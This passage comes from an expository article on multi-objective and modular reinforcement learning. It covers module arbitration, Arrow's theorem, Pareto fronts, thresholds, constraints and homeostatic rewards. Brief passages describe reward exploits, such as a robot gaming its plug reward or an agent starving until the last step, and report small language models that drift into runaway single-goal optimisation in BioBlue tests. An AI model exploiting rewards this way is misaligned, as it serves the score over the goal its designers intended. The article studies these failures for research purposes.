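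The original modules therefore agreed with the score because the same people had written all three. Two designers working separately would probably not have chosen the same rate. They could disagree even if both kept their rewards between −1 and 1, because they might choose different discount factors. A lasting reward difference of 0.1 per step adds up to a difference in value of 1 when γ = 0.9 and 10 when γ = 0.99. Different discount factors may be intentional. *Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior*, a study of people walking through a virtual environment, describes each person as a set of modules with separate rewards and discount factors, and estimates both from the person's movements.

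### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Could a cleverer arbitrator combine modules without anyone having to make their rewards comparable? In 2006, Bhat, Isbell and Mateas argued that no arbitrator can do this in general. Their argument uses a theorem about voting by the economist Kenneth Arrow, with modules as the voters and actions as the candidates. Simpkins and Isbell list five conditions that a good arbitrator should meet:

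- **Universality:** it can handle any set of modules.
- **Unanimity:** if every module prefers action A, the agent takes A.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** whether some third action is available makes no difference to the choice between A and B.
- **Scale invariance:** multiplying all of one module's Q-values by a positive number doesn't change the choice.
- **Non-dictatorship:** no module gets its way every time.

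With three or more actions, no arbitrator meets all five conditions. An example with two modules shows why, if the arbitrator receives only each module's ranking of the actions. Suppose the food module ranks east above north above west, and the wolf module ranks north above west above east. Suppose also that the arbitrator follows the food module on east and north, putting east first. Both modules rank north above west, so by unanimity the arbitrator must do the same. It must therefore put east above west, as the food module does and the wolf module does not. By independence, this result can depend only on how the modules rank east and west, so the arbitrator must follow the food module whenever they rank those two actions this way. Repeating the argument with other rankings extends the result to every pair of actions, which makes the food module a dictator.

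If the first disagreement is settled in favour of the wolf module, that module becomes the dictator in the same way. Treating it as a tie doesn't help, because east then ranks level with north and north ranks above west, so east must rank above west, which again favours the food module. The problem doesn't arise with only two actions, because there is no third action to link the ranking of one pair to the ranking of another.

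The argument depends on the arbitrator having no information beyond the rankings. Scale invariance is meant to guarantee this, since a module's Q-values measure how strongly it prefers an action only in that module's own units. But the condition as Simpkins and Isbell state it also lets the arbitrator use the ratios between a module's values, which stay the same when all the values are multiplied by ten.

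Humphrys describes a rule, adapted from earlier work by Grefenstette, in which the arbitrator multiplies the modules' values instead of adding them. In an example with two modules, going right has values of 0.9 and 0.8, and going left has values of 0.4 and 0.9. The products are 0.72 and 0.36, so the agent goes right. Multiplying one module's values by ten multiplies both products by ten, so the agent still goes right. As long as all values are positive, the rule also satisfies unanimity, independence and non-dictatorship.

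Multiplying the modules' values fails universality, because some modules have negative values, and two negatives multiply to a positive. Even if authors agreed to use only positive rewards, the agent's choice would still depend on where each author put zero. If the first module's author added 1 to every reward, then with γ = 0.9 all its values would rise by 10. The module's ranking of the actions would stay the same, but the products would become 8.72 for right and 9.36 for left, and the agent would go left. Multiplying also sets an exchange rate between modules, since doubling one module's value makes up for halving another's.

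A designer could also rescale every module automatically, for instance by dividing its values in each state by their standard deviation. This cancels any scaling factor the module's author chose, but it violates independence, because the standard deviation depends on which other actions are available. It also gives the wolf module as much influence when the wolf is far away and its values barely differ between actions as when the wolf is on the next square. Humphrys rejected such rescaling because it would have left no easy way to make one goal matter more than another.

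Bhat, Isbell and Mateas proposed dropping non-dictatorship, one of the five conditions in Arrow's theorem. A "benevolent dictator", which Simpkins and Isbell describe as a special module, decides what the agent does and has its own reward for the good of the whole agent. Simpkins and Isbell write that the other four conditions then still hold by the theorem. But the theorem shows only that all five can't hold together, so each new arbitrator needs its own check against the other four.

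The alternative is to give up scale invariance and add the values, as GM-Sarsa does. The theorem is less of an obstacle to this in programs than in elections, because two people writing modules can agree on a common unit, such as a tenth of a meal, while there is no agreed unit for comparing voters' satisfaction. In either case, a person has to supply the comparison. Adding values spreads it over all the modules' rewards, where anyone who edits one may change it by accident, whereas a dictator's reward function holds it in one place, where people can find it and argue about it.

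### Arbi-Q

Bhat and colleagues left open how the dictator should make its decisions. Simpkins and Isbell made it a learner, in an algorithm called Arbi-Q. Its actions are the modules: in each state, it chooses which one will control the agent. A step goes like this:

1. The arbitrator looks up the current state in its own table, which contains one value per module, and usually picks the module with the highest value. Sometimes it picks at random, to explore.
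2. That module picks the move with the highest value in its own table, again with some exploration.
3. The bunny makes the move.
4. The arbitrator receives the global reward and updates the value of picking that module in that state.
5. Every module receives its own reward and updates its value for the move, whether or not the arbitrator picked it.

In Simpkins's example, the wolf is between the bunny and the food. Over the current step and the next, the arbitrator receives a reward of 0.5 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.5 if it picks the food module, which moves the bunny into the wolf, and 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.95 if it picks the wolf module. The arbitrator learns to pick the wolf module when the wolf is close and the food module when the wolf is far away. If it sees the whole grid, its table has 15,625 × 2 = 31,250 entries, half as many as a single learner would need to choose among the bunny's four moves.

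Simpkins and Isbell trained bunnies with GM-Sarsa and with Arbi-Q, first with the original modules and then with the wolf module's rewards multiplied by ten. They paused the training a hundred times to measure the average score per step over a thousand runs. With the original modules, the two methods ended at similar scores. After the multiplication, GM-Sarsa settled at a lower score and Arbi-Q did as well as before.

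Arbi-Q's stability follows almost directly from its design. Multiplying a module's rewards by ten multiplies its Q-values by ten, so the module still proposes the same moves, and the arbitrator never uses the Q-values. The experiment confirms that the arbitrator can learn when to pick each module, at least on a 5×5 grid.

The experiment couldn't have revealed a badly chosen trade-off, because Simpkins and Isbell scored the agents with the same numbers that the arbitrator learned from. Suppose they had set an uneventful step to 0.9 instead of 0.5 in both places. One death would then cancel the gain from nine meals. Arbi-Q would have learned to be more cautious and again scored well. GM-Sarsa with the enlarged wolf rewards, at ten meals per death, would have been close to ideal, and GM-Sarsa with the original modules would have looked like the faulty version. The lower score in the experiment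 therefore shows that multiplying the wolf rewards moved the bunny away from one meal per death. Testing whether one meal per death is a sensible rate would need a measure other than the arbitrator's own reward.

### Weighting the modules

Simpkins and Isbell acknowledge another limitation of Arbi-Q. The bunny's move always comes from one module, so the bunny can't make the best move if no module proposes it. Suppose the modules value three moves as follows.

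| | Food module | Wolf module | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| East | 0.8 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| North | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| West | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

Adding the modules' values selects north, which is nearly as good for each goal as that goal's best move. Arbi-Q can only select east, the move the food module rates highest, or west, the move the wolf module rates highest.

In Gupta and colleagues' version of the bunny world, the predator follows the bunny almost all the time. An arbitrator that gives control to the food module therefore risks the bunny's life, and one that always picks the predator module leaves the food uneaten. They found that Arbi-Q was as insensitive to the modules' scales as Simpkins and Isbell had reported, but it learned slowly and settled on worse policies than the other methods. They also noticed that the two learning curves in the original Arbi-Q paper have different horizontal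 scales, and that Arbi-Q took orders of magnitude longer than GM-Sarsa.

Their own method, GRACIAS, gives the arbitrator finer control. In each state, the arbitrator assigns every module a weight between 0 and 1, and the agent takes the action with the highest weighted sum:

Q_joint(s,a) = w₁(s)Q₁(s,a) + … + w_N(s)Q_N(s,a)

The arbitrator learns the weights from the global reward. If one author made the wolf rewards ten times too large, a weight of 0.1 for that module and 1 for the food module corrects the mistake. GRACIAS includes both the simple sum and Arbi-Q as special cases, since equal weights in every state reproduce the sum, and a weight of 1 for one module with 0 for the rest reproduces Arbi-Q. The modules learn at a faster rate than the arbitrator, so their values nearly settle before the arbitrator's weights change much.

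Gupta and colleagues tested the method on the bunny world, a racetrack and the arcade game Qbert, with five training runs for each algorithm. The simple sum did badly when the modules' scales didn't match. In the bunny world, where the food rewards were much too large, the agent using it ignored the predator and soon died. GRACIAS learned good policies in all three worlds. A single learner with no modules eventually did about as well but took longer to learn. GRACIAS also learned faster when some of its modules were already trained, as they would be if a programmer reused someone else's work.

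Good scales for the simple sum were hard to define in advance. Gupta and colleagues tried a grid of scales and called a setting "comparable" if the simple sum then did about as well as the single learner trained on the global reward, so their definition itself depended on the global reward. In Qbert, no fixed scale was good enough, and they suspect that the importance of each goal changes too much from one state to the next. A scale is easier to choose in the bunny world, because the predator module gives the same value to every move that doesn't lead to immediate death. Any scale works if it gives that module enough influence to rule out the deadly moves and leaves the food module to choose among the rest.

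### The house robot's switch

The house robot, with its dirt, fires, strangers and plug, is a harder test for modules. Humphrys first trained a single learner on the global reward, and it averaged 6.285 points per 100 steps. A hand-written program with strict priorities did better, averaging 8.612. It dealt with fire first, then with people, then emptied the bag if it was full, and otherwise looked for dirt.

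Humphrys then tried a method by Lin that resembles Arbi-Q. Five modules learned to handle dirt, the plug, strangers, family and fire. Each module's reward was either 1 or 0, so nobody had to tune the numbers. A switch learned from the global reward which module should control the robot in each state. This robot scored 13.641, more than twice the single learner's score. It also beat the strict priorities because it could mix its goals, for example by picking up dirt on the way to something else.

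In theory, no arrangement of modules can beat a single learner trained on the global reward, but this is guaranteed only if the learner has a table with an entry for every state and action and unlimited time to fill it. The robot would have needed 10.8 million entries, so Humphrys used neural networks instead. These estimate a value from similar cases, and frequent or large rewards can drown out rare or small ones. The dirt module needs only the direction of the nearest dirt and whether the bag is full, which makes 20 states, so a small table can store its values exactly. The modules therefore made it easier to learn behaviour that earned points, but the points and the exchange rates between them were the same for every robot.

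Humphrys also tested arbitrators that don't learn from the global reward. In W-learning, each module works out how much it would lose if the agent took another module's action instead of its own. A module takes over when its loss is greater than the loss that put the current leader in charge. This aims to keep the worst loss small, so it can select a different action than adding up the modules' values would. In one of Humphrys's examples, each of four modules gives its best action a value of 1. One action is worth 0.99, 0.99, 0.5 and 1 to them, and another is worth 0.7, 0.7, 1 and 0.7. The first has the higher sum, at 3.48 against 3.1, but the second has the smaller worst loss, at 0.3 against 0.5.

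| How the robot chose its actions | Points per 100 steps |
|---|---|
| Single learner | 6.285 |
| Hand-written priorities | 8.612 |
| W-learning, each module seeing only what its goal needs | 13.446 |
| Learned switch | 13.641 |
| W-learning, each module seeing the full state | 14.871 |
| Action with the highest single Q-value | 15.313 |
| W-learning, with losses compared afresh at every step | 18.212 |

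Apart from the switch, the last four methods in the table all depend on the modules' scales, and Humphrys used this deliberately. Scaling up a module's reward leaves its highest-valued actions unchanged but makes its choice prevail more often when modules conflict, so the multiplier sets the importance of the module's goal. If the robot neglects fires, the designer can raise the fire module's multiplier until that module controls the robot in the few states where it needs to. In the bunny world, the same multiplication was an error because nobody had intended to change a goal's importance.

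For the comparison, Humphrys used a genetic algorithm, with 60 candidates over 30 generations, to find the multipliers that earned the most points, rather than setting them by eye. The global reward therefore still determined the trade-off, although the modules never learned from it. Humphrys admits that this can look like extra tuning that the single learner and the switch didn't get. The resulting multipliers are also hard to interpret. In the simplest version of W-learning, they were 0.93 for dirt, 0.67 for fire and 0.01 for the plug, although a fire is worth five times as many points as a piece of dirt. A multiplier matters only where modules disagree, and the plug module's could be close to zero because the other modules brought the robot past the plug often enough.

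### Dividing one reward among the modules

Each module considered so far has its own reward. An agent may instead receive only the global reward and have to work out how much of it to credit to each module. If the robot puts out a fire while there happens to be dirt to its left, a dirt module that receives the same 5 points will learn to associate dirt on the left with reward.

Animals seem to make mistakes of this kind. According to *Place preference and vocal learning rely on distinct reinforcers in songbirds*, the brain can broadcast reinforcement to many circuits at once through chemicals such as dopamine, which sometimes leads animals to pick up superstitious habits. In simple tapping or pecking tasks, they acquire stereotyped body turns or leg movements that did nothing to produce the reward. The problem is especially severe when an animal pursues several goals. Separate reinforcers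 for separate circuits would reduce it, and the paper's title describes distinct reinforcers for place preference and vocal learning in songbirds.

Rothkopf and Ballard proposed a way for modules to divide a global reward G among themselves. Each active module keeps an estimate of its own share, and moves it towards whatever the other active modules' estimates leave unexplained:

share ← (1 − β) × share + β × (G − sum of the other active modules' shares)

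Suppose picking up dirt is worth 1 and putting out a fire 5, and the robot does both at once. With β = 0.5 and both estimates starting at 0, each module moves halfway to 6 and ends up at 3. The estimates now add up to the right total, so more steps of the same kind would not change them. But if the robot next picks up dirt with no fire around, only the dirt module is active and G is 1, so the dirt estimate drops to 2. The next time both are active, the dirt estimate rises to 2.5 and the fire estimate to 3.5. As the two kinds of step alternate, the estimates approach 1 and 5, but modules that are always active together would learn only their combined reward.

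When each module's reward is a share of one global reward, G, the shares are all in the same units, so the modules' values can be added without rescaling. However, each module has to relearn its reward in every new agent, so a programmer can no longer reuse a finished module unchanged. Whoever wrote G still sets the trade-off between the goals.

### Agents with several bodily needs

Animals have to keep several things at a healthy level at once, such as energy, water and temperature, which biologists call homeostasis. *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023) compared two kinds of simulated agent with this problem. One was a single learner with one combined measure of how well it met its needs. The other had a separate module for each need, and the modules competed over each action, as *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes.

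The modular agents kept their needs better satisfied, coped better when the environment changed, and declined less in performance as the number of needs grew. One reason is that they explored without the random moves that designers usually have to add. When the agent gets thirsty, the water module takes it to places where the food module has had little experience, and the food module learns from the trip. A single learner that has found one good routine may have little reason to leave it. The other reason is that each module has a simpler set of values to represent, as with the house robot. An earlier paper, *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (2022), also argues for modules in agents of this kind.

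A natural reward for each module, based on homeostasis, is the amount by which a step brings a need closer to its healthy level. The agent then pays more attention to water as it gets thirstier, without anyone writing a rule for that. But the people writing the modules still have to decide how many degrees of body temperature count as much as a litre of water. If one of them measures water in decilitres instead, thirst becomes ten times as important.

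## When a weighted sum is the wrong form

For some trade-offs, no set of weights is right for adding up the rewards, even after everyone has agreed on units.

Suppose a bunny can live in one of three ways, and the designer calculates the return for each as a pair (food, safety). Feasting in the open gives (10, 0), hiding in the burrow gives (0, 10), and foraging close to the burrow gives (4, 4). Many designers would want the bunny to forage, since feasting leaves it with no safety and hiding leaves it with no food.

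A policy *dominates* another if it is at least as good for every goal and better for at least one. Foraging is safer than feasting and brings more food than hiding, so neither dominates it. All three are *undominated policies*, and together they make up the *Pareto front*.

If food has a weight of w and safety a weight of 1 − w, feasting scores 10w, hiding scores 10(1 − w), and foraging scores 4w + 4(1 − w) = 4. Whatever w is, either feasting or hiding scores at least 5, so foraging never wins. A designer who tuned the weights by trial and error would see the bunny switch from hiding to feasting as w passed 0.5, without ever foraging, and might well mistake this for a fault in the learning algorithm.

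If foraging gave (6, 6) instead, it would win for every w between 0.4 and 0.6. On a graph of food and safety, the straight line from feasting to hiding passes through (5, 5). A weighted sum can select a policy beyond that line but not one that falls short of it. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (Ding, Vamplew and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a fundamental disadvantage of linear weights, which can't find policies in concave parts of the Pareto front.

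A weighted sum treats food and safety as what economists call perfect substitutes, so enough of one always makes up for a lack of the other. *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) contrasts this with left and right shoes. A second left shoe is almost worthless to someone with no right shoe.

### Average returns and single lives

A designer who wants the bunny to forage could replace the sum with a product, so that the utility of a life is food times safety. Feasting and hiding then each have a utility of 0, and foraging has a utility of 16. Some researchers use a function of this kind, called Nash social welfare, to share a system's benefits fairly between several users.

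With a product, unlike a weighted sum, it matters whether the designer averages returns across lives before or after combining them. Suppose the bunny tosses a coin at birth and then feasts or hides for the rest of its life. Its average returns are (5, 5), and their product is 25, so the coin toss looks better than foraging. But in each life the bunny either only feasts or only hides, so its utility is always 0.

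| Policy | Average returns | Utility of the average returns | Average utility of single lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feast | (10, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Hide | (0, 10) | 0 | 0 |
| Forage | (4, 4) | 16 | 16 |
| Toss a coin, then feast or hide | (5, 5) | **25** | 0 |

With u for the utility function and E for an average over lives, the last two columns are

u(E[food], E[safety]) and E[u(food, safety)]

The research literature calls the objective the scalarised expected return when the average over many runs matters, and the expected scalarised return when the outcome of a single run matters. Ding and colleagues give an example of each. A commuter choosing how to travel to work cares about the average over many days and can put up with a rare long delay. A patient weighing a cure against its side effects goes through the treatment only once, so a good average across other patients doesn't help them.

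With a weighted sum, scoring the average returns gives the same result as averaging the scores of individual runs, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. A designer who uses another formula has to choose between the two calculations. If only average returns count, the coin toss dominates foraging, with (5, 5) against (4, 4), so foraging is undominated only among policies without coin tosses. The owner of a hundred robots might send fifty to collect food and keep fifty on guard, but that plan is no use to a single bunny.

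A product also makes the best action depend on the past. If the bunny has collected 2 units of food and 3 of safety, another unit of food raises the product from 6 to 9, while another unit of safety raises it only to 8. With the totals reversed, safety would be the better choice. The usual Q-learning update assumes that rewards add up. Ding and colleagues explain that the agent's state therefore has to include a summary of its rewards so far. This makes the table larger. If each total can be any whole number from 0 to 10, there are 121 combinations for every square where the bunny might stand.

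### Choosing from a menu

A designer who can't say in advance how much safety a given amount of food is worth could compute all the undominated policies and let someone choose among them. Ding and colleagues compare this to planning a trip. A traveller with a fixed budget needs one route, but a traveller who hasn't decided between saving time and money needs to see every route that might turn out best.

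To build such a menu, the learning algorithm keeps a set of return lists for each state where ordinary Q-learning would keep one number:

V(s) = ND[ all r + γv, for every available action and every v in V(s′) ]

Here r is a list of rewards, one per goal, and ND deletes every list that another list dominates. Hu, Zhao and Pan (2025) use this in *A Novel Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Pursuit-Evasion Game* for an agent that has to evade a pursuer, reach a target and avoid obstacles. They first write the reward as a weighted sum, then reject it because trying every combination of three weights is impractical. In one example, three routes have values of (4.8, 3.6, 2.6), (5.4, 3.8, 5.8) and (7.2, 3.4, 6). The second route is better than the first for all three goals, so ND deletes the first. It keeps the other two because each is better than the other for at least one goal.

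The sets can become very large because they combine lists from many later states, so Hu and colleagues keep only an evenly spread sample. In their example, they also discard options by giving priority to the first goal, keeping (4, 2, 1) and dropping (3, 1, 2), although neither dominates the other. This saves computation, but the priority rules out some trade-offs before anyone can choose between them.

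The agent also needs a rule for choosing actions while it is still learning. Hu and colleagues multiply each option's three values and favour the option with the largest product. This rule favours balanced options, since values of (6, 9, 8) give a product of 432, while values of (12, 3, 2) give only 72. As with the multiplied module values in the previous section, the result depends on where zero is set on each goal's scale.

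A menu of policies suits a designer who can recognise a good trade-off but can't put it into numbers. Training one agent for each of a hundred weight settings is a simpler way to build the menu than keeping sets of values, but the menu would then offer only feasting and hiding, and the designer wouldn't learn that the bunny could forage.

### Priorities and thresholds

Another approach is to rank the goals. If safety strictly comes first and food only breaks ties, the bunny hides. A threshold softens this. The agent first maximises

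min(safety, c)

where c is the threshold, and among the policies that do equally well on that, it takes the one with the most food. This rule is called thresholded lexicographic ordering. With c = 4, hiding and foraging both reach the threshold, and foraging brings more food, so the rule selects the policy that no weights could. With c = 5, only hiding qualifies.

With a threshold rule, the designer sets a minimum level of safety instead of an exchange rate between safety and food, which is often easier. But the rule still implies extreme exchange rates. Below the threshold, no amount of food makes up for even a small shortfall in safety, and above it, extra safety matters only for breaking ties. Pihlakas proposes a softer version for many safety goals, in which the penalty grows steeply as the agent moves further from the safe range, so the agent can trade small lapses in safety for other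 gains but not large ones.

Thresholds are also hard to learn when outcomes depend on chance. Ding and colleagues studied this in a tiny world called Space Traders, where a ship flies from planet A to planet B with goods and returns with the payment. It has three options on each leg. The indirect route is slow but always safe, the direct route is faster and succeeds 90 per cent of the time, and the teleporter takes no time and succeeds 85 per cent of the time. That makes nine fixed policies, and the task is to find the fastest one that completes at least 88 per cent of its trips.

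| Way out | Way back | Trips completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | Indirect | 100% | 22 |
| **Direct** | **Indirect** | **90%** | **14.5** |
| Indirect | Direct | 90% | 19.9 |
| Teleport | Indirect | 85% | 8.5 |
| Direct | Direct | 81% | 12.61 |

The other four policies also fall below 88 per cent, so the right policy is to go out by the direct route and come back by the indirect one. Ding and colleagues ran a multi-objective version of Q-learning 20 times, for 20,000 trips each. It settled on this policy in one run and on the reverse order in 13, which is just as safe but more than five time units slower.

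The mistake comes from deciding one step at a time. At planet B, the agent considers only the leg home. The direct route succeeds 90 per cent of the time, which is above the threshold, and it is faster than the indirect one, so the agent takes it regardless of how it reached B. Flying direct from planet A as well would lower the overall chance of success to 81 per cent, which is below the threshold. The agent therefore has to fly out by the indirect route, although taking the risk on that leg instead would have saved more time. To choose correctly at B, it would have to account for the chance of failing on the way there.

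Chance also makes the agent's estimates noisy, and a threshold turns a small error into a large change in behaviour. If a policy that really succeeds 81 per cent of the time has a lucky streak, its estimate can rise above 88 per cent, making it look like the best choice. In two of the 20 runs, the agent ended on a policy below the threshold. Gradually reducing the learning rate to zero removed the noise, but all 20 runs ended on the slower policy.

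Ding and colleagues tried three repairs, and each worked in the original world once the learning rate fell to zero:

- **A different reward.** Losing the ship now cost 1 point, which told the agent at B how risky its outward leg had been. But when they added one extra stop on the direct route out, the agent found the right policy in none of 20 runs with a constant learning rate.
- **Statistics on other trips.** The agent estimated how trips that never reached its current planet had turned out, and included them in its decision. When they swapped the times of the two legs, so that the reverse order became correct, it still chose the old order in all 20 runs.
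- **Commitment in advance.** The agent picked one of the nine complete policies before leaving and stuck to it. This removes the problem at planet B, but the number of policies grows too fast to be practical. With three actions and ten states, there are already 59,049.

Space Traders also contains a real case of the foraging problem. Suppose a designer used a weighted sum in which a completed trip was worth W units of time. The correct policy beats flying indirectly both ways only if W is below 75, because 0.9W − 14.5 must exceed W − 22. It beats teleporting out and returning indirectly only if W is above 120, so no weight satisfies both conditions.

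### Constraints

With a constraint, the designer sets a limit on one goal, and the agent does as well as possible on another within that limit. The usual formal model is a constrained Markov decision process. In the version that *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) defines for tasks without an end, the agent maximises its reward while keeping the long-run average of each cost at or below a limit d. Constraints suit cases where someone already knows the limit, such as the number of traffic violations a regulator will accept.

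Algorithms often enforce the limit with a Lagrange multiplier, λ. Let J be the average reward and C the average cost. The agent maximises

J − λ(C − d)

and after each round of training, the algorithm adjusts λ by a small step η:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(C − d))

The multiplier λ rises while the agent exceeds the cost limit, giving the cost more weight, and falls while the agent is below the limit. For any fixed λ, the objective is a weighted sum of reward and cost, so λ is a weight that the algorithm finds during training. After training, the designer can read λ as an exchange rate between reward and cost.

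The agent still never chooses foraging, because it still maximises a weighted sum at every moment. Suppose the bunny's average safety must be at least 4, and the reward gives food a weight of 1 and safety a weight of λ. The bunny feasts when λ is below 1 and hides when λ is above 1. λ rises while the bunny feasts, because its safety is below the limit, and falls while it hides, because its safety is above the limit. If the bunny feasts in 60 per cent of its lives and hides in the rest, its average returns are 6 for food and 4 for safety. That meets the limit and brings more food than foraging, but in most of its lives the bunny has no safety at all.

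The same happens in Space Traders, where the multiplier settles near 90 time units per completed trip. The best policy is to teleport out and return indirectly when the multiplier is just below that value, and to fly indirectly both ways when it is just above. A trader who used the first policy on 80 per cent of trips and the second on 20 per cent would complete exactly the required 88 per cent, in an average of 11.2 time units, which is faster than any fixed policy that meets the requirement. But an engineer who stopped training and kept the latest policy would have a trader that either misses the requirement or takes 22 time units per trip.

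Agnihotri notes that methods with multipliers often satisfy constraints only weakly or swing back and forth, and develops other algorithms for keeping within limits. Even with better algorithms, the designer still has to choose the limit. If the trader had to complete only 85 per cent of trips instead of 88, the fastest fixed policy would take 8.5 time units per trip instead of 14.5. A designer who chose 88 per cent because it sounded reasonable would have added six time units to each trip without knowing it.

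### Needs that saturate

Food is worth a lot to a hungry animal, little to one that has just eaten, and less than nothing to one that is already too full. A fixed weight gives every meal the same value. Keramati and Gutkin, in *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation*, make the reward depend on the body's condition instead. Each need i has a current level hᵢ and an ideal level hᵢ*, called the setpoint. The *drive* measures how far the body as a whole is from its setpoints:

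d(H) = ( |h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + … )^(1/m)

The reward for a step is the reduction in drive that it brings:

r = d(H before) − d(H after)

With m = n = 2, the drive is the ordinary straight-line distance to the setpoints. Suppose the bunny is 6 units short of food and 2 short of water. Its drive is √(36 + 4) = 6.32. One unit of food reduces this to √(25 + 4) = 5.39, a reward of 0.94. One unit of water reduces it to √(36 + 1) = 6.08, a reward of 0.24. Eating is worth nearly four times as much as drinking, even though no one has given food a larger weight. After the bunny eats four units of food, it is 2 units short of each, and a unit of either gives the same reward.

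| Food deficit | Water deficit | Reward for one unit of food | Reward for one unit of water |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 0 | 2 | −0.24 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 6 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 6 | 0 | 1.00 | −0.08 |

Once the bunny is full, more food lowers its return. Thirst also makes food less rewarding. For a bunny 6 units short of food, a unit is worth 0.94 if it is slightly thirsty and 0.68 if it is very thirsty. Keramati and Gutkin cite experiments in which rats work harder for food when hungry and respond less to it when thirsty. Other findings fit less easily. For example, rats quickly learn to run down an alley for milk they can drink, but not for milk that goes straight into their stomachs, although both reduce hunger.

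The exponents also determine whether food becomes less rewarding as a bunny with no thirst fills up. With m = n = 2, each unit is worth exactly 1 until the bunny is full. The reward tapers off only if n is larger than m. With n = 3 and m = 2, the first unit is worth 3.5 to a bunny 6 units short of full, and the last is worth 1. Keramati and Gutkin print the condition the other way round, as m > n > 2, but with a single need that would make food more rewarding the less hungry the animal was.

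Adding up the rewards over a life gives

d(H₀) − (1 − γ)[d(H₁) + γd(H₂) + γ²d(H₃) + …]

The starting drive d(H₀) is fixed, so an agent that maximises its return also minimises its discounted total of future drives. This is how Keramati and Gutkin reconcile seeking reward with keeping the body stable. It also prevents the house robot's exploit with its plug. The bunny can't gain by getting hungry in order to eat, because it loses as much reward getting hungry as it gains by eating. But if nothing is discounted and the run has a fixed length, all the drives except the first and last cancel out. A bunny could then starve all day and eat just before the end without losing any return.

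The drive function covers only food and water, so the designer must handle danger separately. If the wolf kills the bunny, the run ends and the rewards stop. A bunny whose needs could only get worse would then get a higher total reward by dying, as in the earlier example where every uneventful step was worth −0.1. The designer has to add a penalty for death or count injury as another deviation from a healthy state, and then decide how much death or injury counts relative to hunger.

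Later work has extended the idea. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) replaces the single setpoint with a preferred range, and applies it to a machine's energy, heat and mechanical strain. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024) adds vulnerability, meaning an agent in poor condition may find it harder to look after itself. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) criticizes the earlier framework for keeping the body's state fixed while the agent is inactive, since a real animal gets hungrier even while it sleeps.

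### Testing agents on goals that need balance

An agent may not learn to follow a reward even when the reward has the right shape. To test this, Pihlakas built a set of small grid worlds in which the agent moves around a 5×5 area inside a wall. In the simplest world, it collects as much food as it can. Another adds predators, which wander at random and stay on top of the agent until the agent moves away. In the homeostatic worlds, the agent loses points for having too little or too much food, and in some of them also for having too little or too much drink.

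Pihlakas trained agents with three standard deep-learning algorithms for about a million steps, repeated each experiment 100 times, and tested the agents in layouts they hadn't seen. The table shows two of these algorithms with the simplest type of network. DQN is Q-learning with a neural network instead of a lookup table, and PPO adjusts the policy directly. The table also includes random moves, a program of hand-written rules, and the language model GPT-4o mini for comparison. GPT-4o mini had one practice episode and one test per world.

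| World | Random | DQN | PPO | GPT-4o mini | Hand-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food without limit | 0.85 | 19.88 | 6.14 | 19.95 | 19.90 |
| Food and predators | −3.81 | 19.00 | −22.12 | −67.25 | 18.19 |
| Food, neither too little nor too much | −90.75 | −90.68 | −92.28 | −92.75 | 8.20 |
| Food and drink, likewise | −181.76 | −182.10 | −184.48 | −185.50 | 16.12 |

DQN handled food and predators well, slightly outperforming the hand-written rules. But once food had an upper limit, it did no better than random moves. The tasks were possible, since a few rules solved them. Keeping the same layout for training and testing helped only a little, raising DQN's score in the third world to −72.91. These results may reflect the learning algorithms, or how long they trained, more than homeostatic rewards, because average scores don't show whether an agent ate too much or never learned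 to regulate its eating. The language model's results are based on a single test per world.

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) removes the map to test language models on balancing alone. At each step, the model receives the current levels, its latest rewards and the full history, and replies with the amounts to consume. The rewards are listed separately by purpose, so the model doesn't have to infer them from a total. The paper tests GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, two small models from 2024, with ten runs of 100 steps in each task.

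With one need, the level drifts at random and the model can raise it by consuming. Each unit consumed earns 1 point, but if the level is more than 10 units from its target, the model loses 10 points for every unit between the level and the target. Both models mostly succeeded, and when the level was too high, they correctly waited for it to fall.

With two independent needs, the models often started well and then went wrong. In one run, GPT-4o mini began to overfeed the second need at step 8, and from step 31 it usually consumed 5 more units each time it fed that need. At step 99, it consumed 325 units, and the level was 10,984 above a target of 100. That step earned 325 points for consumption and lost about 110,000 for excess. The behaviour the designers wanted also earned the most reward, so the reward had no loophole here.

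Another task has no upper limit but gives diminishing returns. The model divides up to 10 units per step between two goals, and each reward depends on the logarithm of that goal's running total, so a unit earns more when it goes to the goal with the lower total. The task also penalizes imbalance. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku put everything into the first goal from step 11 on and finished with totals of 1,076 and 154. Its last 10 units earned 0.9 points but would have earned 6.3 in the other goal, and the imbalance penalty on that step alone was 460 points.

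Telling the models explicitly to balance the goals helped, but some runs still failed. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta add in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* that models which had switched to a single goal usually didn't recover. It is less clear how often this happens, because Pihlakas and Kuriakose published selected runs and the raw data rather than overall failure rates. We also can't infer much from such small, old models about the far more capable ones in use at the end of 2026.

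The cause is also uncertain. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suspect that the weighted sums common in training language models may teach them to favour one goal, but they also suggest that a model may be continuing the pattern of its own earlier answers. The steady increase by 5 looks like such a pattern. Models that had only learned to add rewards with fixed weights would still have had reason to avoid a loss of 110,000 points.

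### Can one number be enough?

These alternatives bear on a dispute over the reward hypothesis, the assumption that one number can express any goal. In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argued that maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence and its abilities. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022). As Pihlakas reports, they argue that agents need several objectives, including safety, and utility functions to combine them.

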